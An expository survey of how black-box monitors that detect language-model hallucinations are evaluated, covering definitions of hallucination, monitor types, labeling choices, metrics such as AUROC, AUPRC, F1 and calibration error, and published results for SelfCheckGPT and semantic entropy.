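# How accurately black-box monitors detect language-model hallucinations

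## What a hallucination monitor is and how it is tested

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each from candidates to which it has given probabilities. This process produces fluent text whether or not the content is true. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines a hallucination as content that reads well but is factually wrong or lacks support in outside evidence. A hallucination monitor, which many papers call a detector, reads a model's output and estimates whether it is false or unsupported. Developers can use one to hold back a doubtful answer or pass it to a person for checking.

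Measuring how accurate such a monitor is turns out to be awkward, because the tester must first settle what counts as a hallucination.

### Factuality and faithfulness

An output fails on factuality when it disagrees with the world, and on faithfulness when it contradicts or goes beyond a supplied source, such as an article the model had to summarize. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the two verdicts differ. A model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. This reply passes on factuality because it is true, but fails on faithfulness because it contradicts the passage. The answer "221B Baker Street" would have passed on faithfulness and failed on factuality.

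The confusion arose as the meaning of "hallucination" changed. Liu and colleagues trace the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarization then applied it to any statement the source did not support, even a true one. They also separated intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither confirms nor rules out. Once models began answering questions without a source, people increasingly used the term for false statements. Alansari and Luqman also count it as a faithfulness failure when a model ignores an instruction, for instance by writing a full paragraph when the user asked for one sentence.

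Liu and colleagues propose that testers state what they take as the reference for truth, which part of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Under their definition, testers break the output into claims and use the reference and the conflict rule to label each claim true, false or unknown. The output counts as a hallucination if and only if at least one claim is false. One wrong date therefore makes a long, otherwise correct answer a hallucination, while a claim that nobody can check does not count against it. The conflict rule settles the Holmes dispute, which is about whether the passage overrides general knowledge.

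### What a monitor can see

Monitors also differ in how much of the model they can inspect. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing monitors, uses three levels of access. A black-box monitor uses only text: the question, the answer, and any further answers it requests. A gray-box monitor also uses the probabilities the model gave to its tokens, on the theory that a low probability at a name or date may indicate a guess. A white-box monitor also uses the model's internal states, the numbers that pass between its layers as it writes.

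Papers define black-box, gray-box and white-box access differently. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how hallucination benchmarks differ, classifies token probabilities as white-box access. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) classifies semantic entropy, a measure of how widely repeated answers spread over different meanings, as a black-box method. Li and colleagues, whose version needs likelihoods from the model, classify it as gray-box.

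Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can have all three levels. Users of closed models get only what the company chooses to return through its programming interface, which is increasingly just text. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.2*, token log-probabilities were available only when the model's reasoning was turned off. *Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI's guide to its November 2026 models, lists both log-probabilities and temperature, the setting for how random the answers are, as unsupported. A user can therefore ask GPT-6.2 the same question five times but cannot choose how much the answers vary. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets developers call Claude models with OpenAI's software. This layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and returns one answer per request, but the page does not describe Anthropic's own interface.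 The evidence for Google's models is thinner. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, the user J_Kvt reported getting log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from its successors.

### Two families of black-box monitor

Suppose someone asks a model for a short biography of Edith Pallow, a botanist invented for this example, and the reply contains this sentence: "Pallow grew up in Leeds, studied at Edinburgh and published a guide to Orkney's plants in 1958." In this example, Pallow actually studied at Glasgow, but the rest of the sentence is correct.

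A score-based monitor derives a risk score from the model's own behaviour, without outside evidence. It usually does this by repeating the request, here five times, and comparing the new replies with the original. All five give Leeds and mention the guide of 1958, but for the university two give Glasgow, one Manchester, one Durham and only one Edinburgh. Four of the five replies disagree with the original about the university, so a simple monitor would give that claim a risk of 0.8 and everything else a risk of 0. This method assumes that a model tends to repeat what it has learned, whereas its guesses change from one attempt to the next. The monitor has to compare meaning, since "read botany at Edinburgh University" differs from the original only in wording. SelfCheckGPT, a monitor of this kind, tests whether the further replies support or contradict the first. A variant that uses less compute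 asks the model how confident it is, instead of repeating the request, and uses the number it gives.

A retrieval-based monitor looks for evidence instead. It typically begins with claim decomposition, splitting the text into short statements that it can check one at a time, such as "Pallow grew up in Leeds", "Pallow studied at Edinburgh" and "Pallow published a guide to Orkney's plants in 1958". It then searches for each statement, on the web or in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia, and passes the results to a document checker, a model that decides whether a given document supports a given claim. An obituary saying that Pallow studied at Glasgow would contradict the second statement, so the monitor would flag that statement. FActScore and SAFE both work roughly this way. When the user has supplied the source, as in summarization, the monitor needs only the document checker. It then tests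 faithfulness to the source, so it doesn't catch errors that the text repeats from the source.

The two families of monitor make different errors. If the model picked up "Edinburgh" from a mistaken web page, it may give that answer all five times, and the score-based monitor will measure perfect agreement despite the error. Belikova and Rykov call consistency "only an indirect proxy for factual support". The retrieval-based monitor might catch the error, but only if it can find the obituary and doesn't confuse Pallow with someone of the same name.

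Some monitors belong to neither family. Hayes and colleagues trained a small model on answers that a text-matching program or another language model had already graded. It reads a question and an answer once and outputs a probability that the answer is correct, without using repeated answers or searching.

### The five steps of an accuracy test

To test any of these monitors, researchers choose prompts, generate outputs, label them, have the monitor score them, and compute a metric. Li and colleagues organize their benchmark in this order, and they built it because earlier studies had made different choices at nearly every stage. Belikova and Rykov treat an accuracy score as a property of the monitor and the benchmark together. They consider scores from two benchmarks directly comparable only if the targets, units, labels, metrics and examples are sufficiently alike.

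The choice of prompts determines how often the model will be wrong. Developers need examples of errors to build and test a monitor, and strong models make few errors on easy questions. Hayes and colleagues therefore favoured benchmarks on which strong models answer between 20% and 80% of questions correctly. This range suits training and statistical analysis, but the base rate, the share of outputs that are wrong, may be far higher than in ordinary use. A monitor that looks helpful when half the answers are wrong can produce mostly false alarms when only one in fifty is wrong.

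The meaning of disagreement between a model's answers also depends on the prompt. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) presents 539 sets of three matched questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one has several, and one lacks the context needed to answer it. One question with several right answers asks the model to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. A model that says "Royalists" once and "Parliamentarians" the next time has made no mistake, but a monitor that counts disagreement will raise its risk score. Including many such questions makes a test harder for score-based monitors, but omitting them hides a problem that users will encounter.

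Belikova and Rykov sort the outputs used in tests into three kinds by origin. Natural outputs are whatever the model writes when it does the task. Semi-natural outputs are also the model's own, but the tester sets up conditions likely to cause errors, as in the PsiloQA benchmark, where the model had to answer without the context it needed. In synthetic benchmarks, the tester creates the errors, for example by inserting false facts into text. Synthetic errors are easy to produce and to balance by type, but they may carry traces of how they were made, and a monitor that has learned those traces will do worse on real mistakes. The sampling temperature also matters, because near zero a model gives almost the same answer every time, which leaves a score-based monitor little to compare. Li and colleagues drew five extra answers per prompt at a temperature of 1.0 and gave the same five to every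 monitor that needed them, so that no monitor benefited from a luckier draw.

A person or a program then labels each output, and the test treats that label as true. A fabricated output is an answer or claim labeled false or unsupported. Fabricated outputs form the positive class, which the monitor should catch. For short answers, a program can match the text against a reference answer, as Hayes and colleagues did for 15 of their 20 benchmarks. Matching can fail when a correct answer is worded unexpectedly, so testers often use an LLM judge, a language model that assigns the labels, usually with a reference answer provided. Li and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge and gave it the reference answers, plus known wrong answers where the dataset had them. A judge can also mislabel an output, and the test then counts a monitor's correct verdict as an error.

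Even a perfect judge needs a rule for outputs that are neither right nor wrong, most obviously refusals. Li and colleagues drop refusals from the test, whereas Hayes and colleagues keep them and label them incorrect. If 60 of 100 replies are correct, 30 are wrong and 10 are refusals, keeping the refusals instead of dropping them raises the base rate from 33% to 40%. A quarter of the outputs labeled incorrect are then replies such as "I don't know", which are easy to recognize and mislead nobody. Unanswerable questions also need a rule. In *Why Don't You Know?* the judge marks any definite answer to an underspecified question as incorrect, even one that happens to be true, and accepts only a request for clarification.

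Claims that nobody can verify are harder to classify. If no surviving document records where Pallow studied, the statement about Edinburgh is unknown under Liu and colleagues' definition. FActScore has only two labels, supported and unsupported, so it would label the same statement unsupported, as it does errors.

The tester decides what a monitor may use when it scores outputs: the collection a retrieval-based monitor searches, or the number of repeated answers a score-based monitor receives and the model that generates them. Hayes and colleagues ran score-based methods on repeats from the model that had written the answers and, in part of their comparison, on repeats from a small stand-in model. Repeats from the stand-in measure whether the stand-in is unsure, rather than the model under test. Their own monitor can receive the name of the benchmark along with the question, which may indicate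 how hard the question is but would not come with an ordinary user's question. If a monitor learns from labelled examples, the tester also needs to keep all answers to a given question in either the training set or the test set, as Hayes and colleagues did.

The last step is to compare the monitor's scores with the labels. Most monitors output a risk score rather than a yes or no, so the tester can either set a threshold and count hits and false alarms, or measure how well the scores rank fabricated outputs above correct ones across all thresholds. A monitor can rank outputs well and still have no threshold that gives a particular user an acceptable balance of hits and false alarms.

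### What the monitor judges

Labelling, scoring and the metric also depend on how much text each verdict covers. Li and colleagues judge whole responses, partly because smaller units are hard to define consistently across summaries, computer code and mathematics. A verdict on the whole response suits a system that must either show an answer or withhold it, but for Pallow's biography it would indicate only that there is an error somewhere in the text. A verdict on each sentence narrows the search, though the whole sentence about Edinburgh would be marked wrong even though most of its content is correct.

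Judging individual claims gives more detail, but the score then depends on how the text is split. The Pallow sentence is two-thirds correct when split into three claims. A different splitter might separate the guide from its date, making four claims, three of them correct. The score would then rise to 75%, although no fact or verdict had changed. Splitters also differ in which statements they discard as uncheckable. Belikova and Rykov therefore regard splitting as part of the monitor rather than neutral preparation, and warn that a claim-level result can mix up the quality of the splitting with the quality of the checking. A tester can combine verdicts on claims into a verdict on the response, but can't tell from a response verdict alone which claim was wrong.

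The smallest unit is the span, a stretch of text that the monitor marks as wrong. Annotators can disagree about where an error begins. One may mark "Edinburgh" and another "studied at Edinburgh". If the monitor marks "Edinburgh" and the label is the longer phrase, a metric that requires identical boundaries gives a score of zero. A metric that divides the number of shared characters by the number of characters either side marked gives 9/20, or 0.45. Belikova and Rykov studied such differences in Mu-SHROOM, a dataset that keeps several annotators' markings for each text. They compared 6,280 pairs of differing annotations and found that in 22% of them, both annotators had marked the same places, but one had marked them more tightly. They also scored a single prediction against labels at the level of characters, words, entities and sentences, using the customary metric for each, and the scores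 ranged from 0.27 to 1.00.

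## The metrics and what each leaves out

Suppose a monitor scores ten answers for risk on a scale from 0 to 1. The four fabricated answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and the six correct answers score 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The fabricated answers score higher on average, but a correct answer has the second-highest score and a fabricated one has the third-lowest. A metric reduces these scores and labels to a single number, so it always leaves out something that some user of the monitor will care about.

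### Verdicts at one threshold

A developer picks a threshold, and the monitor flags every answer whose risk score is above it. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) instead flag answers whose score is below the threshold, because their monitors output confidence rather than risk.

At a threshold of 0.6, the example monitor flags three answers. Two are fabricated (true positives, TP) and one is correct (a false positive, FP). It misses two fabricated answers (false negatives, FN) and passes five correct ones (true negatives, TN). The table's last column gives results for a trivial monitor that flags all ten answers.

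| Metric | Formula | Threshold of 0.6 | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| False-alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all answers | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Macro F1 | average of F1 for fabricated and F1 for correct answers | 0.67 | 0.29 |
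| Balanced accuracy | (recall + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Recall matters most to someone worried about missing errors, and precision matters most to someone who has to check the flags. Accuracy is easy to misread because a monitor that never flags anything is 60% accurate here, where 40% of answers are fabricated, and would be 95% accurate if only 5% were.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. It ignores the correct answers that the monitor passes, so flagging everything scores the same 0.57 as the real monitor. Macro F1 includes them by also computing F1 with correct answers as the class to find (0.77 in the example) and averaging the two scores. Balanced accuracy also exposes a monitor that flags everything, because such a monitor scores exactly 0.50 whatever the mix of answers.

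Flagging every answer gives an F1 of 2b / (1 + b), where b is the base rate of wrong answers, so a high F1 can mean little when b is high. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six monitors on 600 answers from four small models. The models got 93% of the answers wrong on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), 74% on Natural Questions (questions from Google searches), and 2.5% on multiple-choice science questions. Cherif tuned thresholds on Natural Questions and applied them to the other two sets. Averaged over the six monitors, F1 was 0.85 on TruthfulQA and 0.06 on the science questions. Flagging every answer, which requires no monitor, would have scored 0.96 and 0.05, so the monitors did worse than this baseline on TruthfulQA and about the same on the science questions.

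### Ranking across all thresholds

AUROC avoids the choice of threshold. It takes every possible pair of one fabricated and one correct answer and counts how often the fabricated one has the higher score:

AUROC = (pairs where the fabricated answer scores higher + half the tied pairs) / (fabricated answers × correct answers)

In the example, the fabricated answer at 0.9 outscores all six correct answers. The one at 0.7 outscores five, the one at 0.4 four, and the one at 0.2 two. The fabricated answer therefore scores higher in 17 of 24 pairs, or 0.71. *Semantic Volume* (2025) defines the same metric as the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. The name, area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, comes from a plot of recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold is lowered. The area under that curve equals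 the share of correctly ordered pairs. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Because AUROC ignores thresholds, it gives equal weight to every part of the ranking. Suppose a second monitor ranks one correct answer first, then three fabricated ones, three correct, one fabricated and two correct. It also gets 17 of 24 pairs right. A user who tolerates one false alarm would catch three fabrications with the second monitor and two with the first. A user who tolerates none would catch one with the first and none with the second. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) constructs a similar case for classifiers, in which two sets of scores have AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.78 but only one contains a group of highly reliable predictions.

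AUROC also puts monitors that give only a yes or no at a disadvantage. Their scores contain many ties, and their AUROC equals their balanced accuracy. If the example monitor reported only its flags at 0.6, its AUROC would drop from 0.71 to 0.67. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) compares TokenHD, which gives each token a graded score, with critic models that only mark passages as wrong. The larger TokenHD model beat the best critic by 0.04 to 0.09 on each of four benchmarks. The paper notes that graded scores carry more information for ranking, so some of that lead may come from the output format.

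AUROC estimates are very noisy on small tests. Without the correct answer at 0.8, the AUROC in the example would have been 0.80. The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of answers in the rarer class. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested two small models on 200 trivia questions each, and one got 12 right and the other 5. Word overlap between repeated answers had the highest AUROC on one model (0.84), and semantic entropy had the highest on the other (0.89). But the 95% confidence intervals were 0.13 to 0.36 wide, and the paper treats word overlap as statistically tied with the consistency-based monitors on both models.

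### Reversing a score

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the monitor tends to give correct answers higher risk scores than incorrect ones. Replacing each score s with 1 − s reverses the ranking of every pair, so the new AUROC is 1 minus the old one. The example monitor would go from ranking 17 pairs correctly to 7, and its AUROC would fall from 0.71 to 0.29. The same change would raise a monitor's AUROC from 0.29 to 0.71.

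Reversing a monitor's score is sometimes justified. If the monitor outputs confidence and the test expects risk, the developer should reverse the score, and can tell so from the monitor's definition before seeing any labels. But if the tester picks the direction by looking at the test labels, which nobody has in actual use, the reported figure is always at least 0.5 and a monitor can no longer fail the test. *Graph Anomaly Detection as Finite-Horizon Control* (2026), a paper on finding unusual items in networks, calls such a reversal "an oracle operation" and keeps the reversed figures out of its main results.

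Cherif reversed three of the six monitors after finding that they ranked answers backwards. This raised semantic entropy's score from 0.30 to 0.70 on the science questions and a retrieval-based monitor's score from 0.38 to 0.62 on TruthfulQA. Cherif took this as evidence of "genuine detection capability" that the wrong direction had hidden, and suggested that semantic entropy had ranked answers backwards because small models settle on one popular misconception when they are wrong but phrase correct answers in more varied ways.

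Only 5 of the 200 answers to the science questions were fabricated, which is too few to support that. For a score that carries no information, the standard deviation of AUROC is roughly the square root of (m + n + 1) / (12mn), where m and n are the numbers of fabricated and correct answers. With 5 and 195, this is 0.13. A monitor with no predictive value would score at least 0.20 away from 0.5, as a score of 0.30 does, about one time in eight. It would average about 0.60 if the tester always chose the direction that scored higher. The retrieval-based result is about as likely to arise by chance. When Cherif pooled all 600 answers, that monitor scored 0.454 after reversal, so it would have scored 0.546 in its original direction. A convincing test would fix the direction on one set of answers and measure AUROC on another.

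Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, handled the same problem differently. One of their own methods, which measures how much a model's internal activations vary between repeated answers, scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA. They left 0.27 in the table and gave the reversed figure, 0.73, in a note, explaining that the model confidently repeats popular myths.

Readers can also check results for signs of reversal. In the main results of Li and colleagues, more than a dozen AUROCs lie between 0.50 and 0.51 and none lies below 0.50. If the directions had been fixed in advance, some of the weakest methods should have fallen below 0.50 by chance. Choosing directions by label would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that anyone did so.

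### The effect of the base rate

Recall uses only the fabricated answers and the false-alarm rate only the correct ones, so neither depends on how common fabrication is. Precision mixes the two groups. With base rate b,

precision = b × recall / (b × recall + (1 − b) × false-alarm rate)

Precision depends on how common fabricated answers are, even when a monitor's recall, false-alarm rate and AUROC stay the same. If 500 of 1,000 answers are fabricated, a monitor with a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 flags 400 fabricated answers and 50 correct ones, for a precision of 0.89. If only 50 are fabricated, it flags 40 fabricated answers and 95 correct ones, and precision falls to 0.30. To get back to 0.89 at the same recall, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.005.

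Many tests use a base rate near one half. *Semantic Volume* kept 2,500 fabricated and 2,500 correct answers for its comparison. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the HaluEval benchmark is balanced, whereas real-world data are skewed. Precision and F1 from such tests describe a system that is wrong about half the time. Developers who have an estimate of their own base rate can put it into the formula above if the test reports recall and the false-alarm rate separately.

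Researchers prefer AUROC partly because it stays stable when the base rate of errors changes. Hussain and Kantarcioglu chose it because their six datasets differ in balance. But it is stable only if the mix of error types stays the same. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) shows that with two types of error, overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each type, weighted by how common each is. Suppose a monitor scores 0.9 on errors that change from one attempt to the next and 0.5 on errors that the model repeats. If the two are equally common, its overall AUROC is 0.70. If 80% of the errors are repeated ones, it is 0.58. A newer model that makes fewer errors but repeats a larger share of them could therefore lower a monitor's AUROC.

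AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, does depend on the base rate. A common way to compute it is to go down the ranking, note the precision at each fabricated answer, and average the results. In the example those precisions are 1/1, 2/3, 3/5 and 4/8, which average 0.69. Random scores would give about 0.40, the base rate. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting unfamiliar conditions in reinforcement learning, reports both metrics on the grounds that they measure different properties.

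An AUPRC means little without the base rate, because random guessing would score an AUPRC equal to the base rate. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on models that answer questions about medical images. RadFlag, a black-box monitor that compares repeated answers, had an AUPRC of 0.73 on a model that fabricated 76.5% of its answers. That is below the chance level of 0.765, and its AUROC of 0.37 means it usually ranked fabricated answers as less suspicious than the others. A monitor based on token probabilities would look worse than RadFlag by AUPRC alone, with 0.62 on another model, but the base rate there was 44.1% and its AUROC was 0.75.

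AUPRC is most useful when fabrications are rare and someone has to review the flags in order, starting with the highest-scored. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection* prefers it for finding wrong tokens because most tokens are correct even in a wrong response. When errors are rare, a false-alarm rate that looks tiny on an ROC curve can still produce far more false flags than true ones, and AUPRC shows this.

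### Limits on false alarms and refusals

Users often know in advance how many false alarms they can tolerate. In that case, a tester can measure recall at a fixed false-alarm rate by lowering the threshold until the false-alarm rate reaches the limit, then reporting recall. The example monitor's recall is 0.25 if it may flag none of the correct answers, 0.50 if it may flag one in six, and 0.75 if it may flag two in six.

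When missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm, the tester can fix recall and report the false-alarm rate instead. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* (2026) reports this rate at a recall of 0.95 for a medical classifier that must recognize unfamiliar samples. In the ten-answer example, any recall above 0.75 requires catching all four fabrications. The threshold must then be just below 0.2, which also flags four of the six correct answers.

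Both figures need plenty of data at the chosen point. With 200 correct answers, a false-alarm rate of 1% means that only two were wrongly flagged. The tester also uses labels to set the threshold, which may give a different false-alarm rate on later questions.

Other systems refuse to answer when the risk is high, and their developers want to know how accurate the remaining answers will be. Refusing the three riskiest answers in the example raises accuracy from 0.60 (6/10) to 0.71 (5/7). A perfect monitor would raise it to 0.86 (6/7). Repeating the calculation for every number of refusals gives a rejection curve. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), a study of programs that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning, defines each point on the curve as the mean quality of the outputs that remain after the most uncertain share is removed.

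One of two common ways to summarize the curve is the area under the rejection–accuracy curve, or AURAC, which is roughly the average accuracy over all the refusal levels. In the example, averaging over zero to nine refusals gives 0.75. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025), which tests black-box monitors, reports AURAC alongside AUROC for systems that refuse the questions they are most likely to get wrong. AURAC also depends on the underlying model's accuracy. If a model is right 95% of the time, refusing questions at random already gives 0.95.

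The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) removes most of that effect by placing the monitor between random refusal and an oracle, which refuses all the fabricated answers first:

PRR = (area for the monitor − area for random refusal) / (area for the oracle − area for random refusal)

With the averages from the example, the ratio is (0.749 − 0.600) / (0.887 − 0.600), or 0.52. A ratio of 1 means perfect refusals, and 0 means refusals no better than chance. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) calls uncertainty estimates that produce a negative ratio "perverse", because they are higher for accurate outputs than for errors. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) notes that the ratio, unlike AUROC, also works with graded quality. A tester can therefore use it for summaries or translations that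 are partly right.

Papers compute the ratio over different portions of the curve. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs* stops at a 50% refusal rate, because a system that refuses more than half of all requests is rarely practical. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) stops at 10% on one dataset and 30% on another, to match how common hallucinations are in each. The cutoff can affect the ratio more than the choice of monitor does. In the example, the ratio is 0.52 over the whole curve, 0.37 up to five refusals and a perfect 1.00 up to one refusal, because the answer ranked riskiest is fabricated.

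### Scores as probabilities

None of the ranking metrics tests whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of fabrication. A monitor with that property is calibrated. Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, argue that production systems need it because developers must set thresholds that balance missed errors against false alarms. If the scores are true probabilities, the best threshold follows from the costs:

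threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm and the monitor's scores are calibrated probabilities of hallucination, the developer should flag every answer that scores above 0.1. With uncalibrated scores, the same rule could flag nearly every answer or almost none.

Expected calibration error groups answers into bins by score, then averages the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of answers that are fabricated, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. If we split the example at 0.5, the four answers in the upper bin have an average score of 0.725 and half are fabricated, so the gap is 0.225. The six answers in the lower bin have an average score of 0.23 and a third are fabricated, so the gap is 0.10. The calibration error is 0.4 × 0.225 + 0.6 × 0.10, or 0.15. Giving each distinct score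 its own bin raises it to 0.39. A calibration error is therefore hard to interpret without the number of bins, especially in a small test.

Calibration error also doesn't measure ranking. A monitor that gave all ten answers a score of 0.4 would have a calibration error of zero but be useless for telling them apart. Semantic entropy came close to this in Cherif's results. After reversal, it had the lowest calibration error of the six monitors, 0.083, but an AUROC of 0.527. A monitor based on agreement between repeated answers had a calibration error of 0.372 and a better AUROC of 0.638. The second monitor is more promising because a developer with some labeled answers can rescale its scores to match observed rates without changing their order, whereas such rescaling can't improve a poor ranking.

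A single correction for all inputs may still leave a monitor overconfident on one subject and underconfident on another. Valentin and colleagues therefore use multicalibration, which adjusts scores within possibly overlapping groups of inputs.

The Brier score measures calibration and ranking together. It is the average squared difference between the monitor's score and the outcome, counting fabricated as 1 and correct as 0, and lower is better. The example monitor gets 0.219. Scoring every answer at the base rate of 0.4 would give 0.24, so the monitor is only slightly better than a constant guess. At a base rate of b, that constant guess gets b × (1 − b), which is below 0.05 when 5% of answers are fabricated. A low Brier score on a test with few fabricated answers may therefore be no better than a constant guess would get. The metric suits a system that shows the user a probability or passes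 it to another program, but it adds little for a reviewer who only reads the top of a ranked list.

### One monitor, many scores

Belikova and Rykov give a formula for their view that a score belongs to a monitor and a benchmark together. They describe a benchmark B by its examples, the origin of its outputs, the unit it judges, its set of labels, its labeling rule and its metric. The score of monitor d on benchmark B is then

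S(d; B) = the average, over the benchmark's examples, of metric(converted output of d, label)

A monitor's output may have to be converted before a benchmark can score it. The monitor may output 0.7 when the benchmark requires a yes or no, or give verdicts on individual claims when the benchmark requires one on the whole response. Someone has to choose a threshold or a rule for combining the verdicts, and this choice is easy to overlook but affects the result. In the formula, only d comes from the monitor itself, and the other terms come from the benchmark or the link between the two.

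The argument doesn't show how much this matters in practice. Scores could change from one benchmark to another while the monitors' ranking stayed the same, and experiments are needed to test whether the ranking does stay the same.

Belikova and Rykov tested the effect of the metric separately from any monitor by scoring human annotators against each other. They used the English test set of Mu-SHROOM, which has 154 texts and 1,665 sets of annotators' markings. They treated one annotator's markings as the prediction and combined those of the other annotators into a reference. In 376 cases, the prediction lay strictly inside the reference, as "Edinburgh" lies inside "studied at Edinburgh". These predictions had an average F1 of 0.03 when boundaries had to match exactly and 0.61 under character F1, which counts shared characters.

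They also propose their own metric, Span Coverage F1. Its precision is the share of predicted spans that lie entirely inside a reference span, and its recall is the share of reference spans that contain at least one predicted span. All 376 cases score 1.00 on it by construction. Changing the reference can move two metrics in opposite directions. Belikova and Rykov replaced a narrow reference, containing the characters that most of the other annotators had marked, with a broad one containing everything that any of them had marked. Exact F1 fell from 0.29 to 0.07, and Span Coverage F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.75.

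Span Coverage F1 gives a score of 1.00 to a prediction that marks a single character inside each reference span, although that prediction covers only 3.1% of the text in those spans on average. The paper that reports this result recommends reporting the metric next to a metric of overlap. A reviewer who only needs to know where to look could accept the coverage score, but a program that deletes whatever the monitor marks would need accurate boundaries.

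## Developers' own tests of score-based monitors

Most score-based monitors first appeared in papers by their developers, who also chose the test questions, the labels and the competing methods. These papers are the best source on how the monitors work, but their accuracy figures need more caution. Most of the figures come from models that are now obsolete, such as GPT-3 and LLaMA 2, so results from before 2025 don't show how accurate the monitors are on current models.

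### SelfCheckGPT

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had GPT-3 write one passage at temperature 0 and 20 more from the same prompt at temperature 1.0. Their monitor scores each sentence of the first passage by how well the 20 samples support it, and they tried five ways of measuring that support.

For the test, GPT-3 wrote Wikipedia-style articles on 238 subjects from WikiBio, a dataset of Wikipedia biographies. Annotators labeled 39.9% of the 1,908 sentences entirely wrong, 33.1% partly wrong and 27.0% accurate. Two people annotated 201 of the sentences. Their agreement on whether a sentence contained an error had a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When they disagreed, the sentence received the harsher label.

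The table gives the AUPRC of each variant for finding sentences with any error and for finding accurate ones.

| Method | How it scores a sentence | Finding errors | Finding accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Similarity to the closest sentence in each sample | 0.820 | 0.442 |
| Question answering | Turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions and counts how often the samples lead to a different answer | 0.843 | 0.481 |
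| Unigram | Finds the word in the sentence that is rarest across the samples | 0.856 | 0.585 |
| NLI | A small model estimates the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence | 0.925 | 0.661 |
| Prompt | Asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence | 0.934 | 0.671 |
| GPT-3 probabilities, least likely token | No samples needed | 0.875 | 0.505 |
| GPT-3 probabilities, average | No samples needed | 0.832 | 0.540 |
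| Chance | | 0.730 | 0.270 |

The best variant scored 0.934, but guessing at random would score about 0.73 because 73% of the sentences contain an error. The variant covers 76% of the distance from chance to a perfect score, compared with 54% for a score based on GPT-3's least likely token. Three of the five variants were worse than that token-based score at finding errors, so sampling alone did not produce the gain. The gain came from the two variants that used a trained model to judge contradiction or support (NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies or contradicts another).

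The winning variant also benefited from using a newer model, ChatGPT, as its checker. Manakul and colleagues compared ChatGPT with GPT-3 as checkers of GPT-3's text, using four samples. ChatGPT's scores for whole passages had a correlation of 0.765 with the human ratings, compared with 0.731 for GPT-3's. With 20 samples, ChatGPT's correlation rose only to 0.783. The variant also needs a lot of computation. A passage has eight sentences on average, so checking each one against 20 samples takes about 160 calls to the checker.

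Users who can't see a model's token probabilities might estimate them with another model. When Manakul and colleagues used LLaMA-30B as a stand-in for GPT-3, its average token probability scored 0.754 at finding errors, barely above chance. They suggest that models differ in style, so a stand-in assigns low probabilities to ordinary words merely because it would have phrased the sentence differently.

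They also replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the subject's real Wikipedia article. The prompt variant's score for finding sentences with any error hardly changed, going from 0.934 to 0.936. Its score on a harder task, finding entirely wrong sentences in passages that were not fabricated throughout, rose from 0.532 to 0.653, with chance at 0.297. The samples were thus almost as useful as the real article for the easier task, but clearly worse for the harder one.

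Developers still use the word-counting approach, which takes little compute. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a 2026 framework, includes a version that pools the counts of words with nearly the same meaning.

### Semantic entropy

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and semantic entropy is computed over the meanings of a model's answers instead of their wordings. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. The entropy over the three answers is 0.94, but it falls to 0.33 if the two versions of "Paris" count as one answer.

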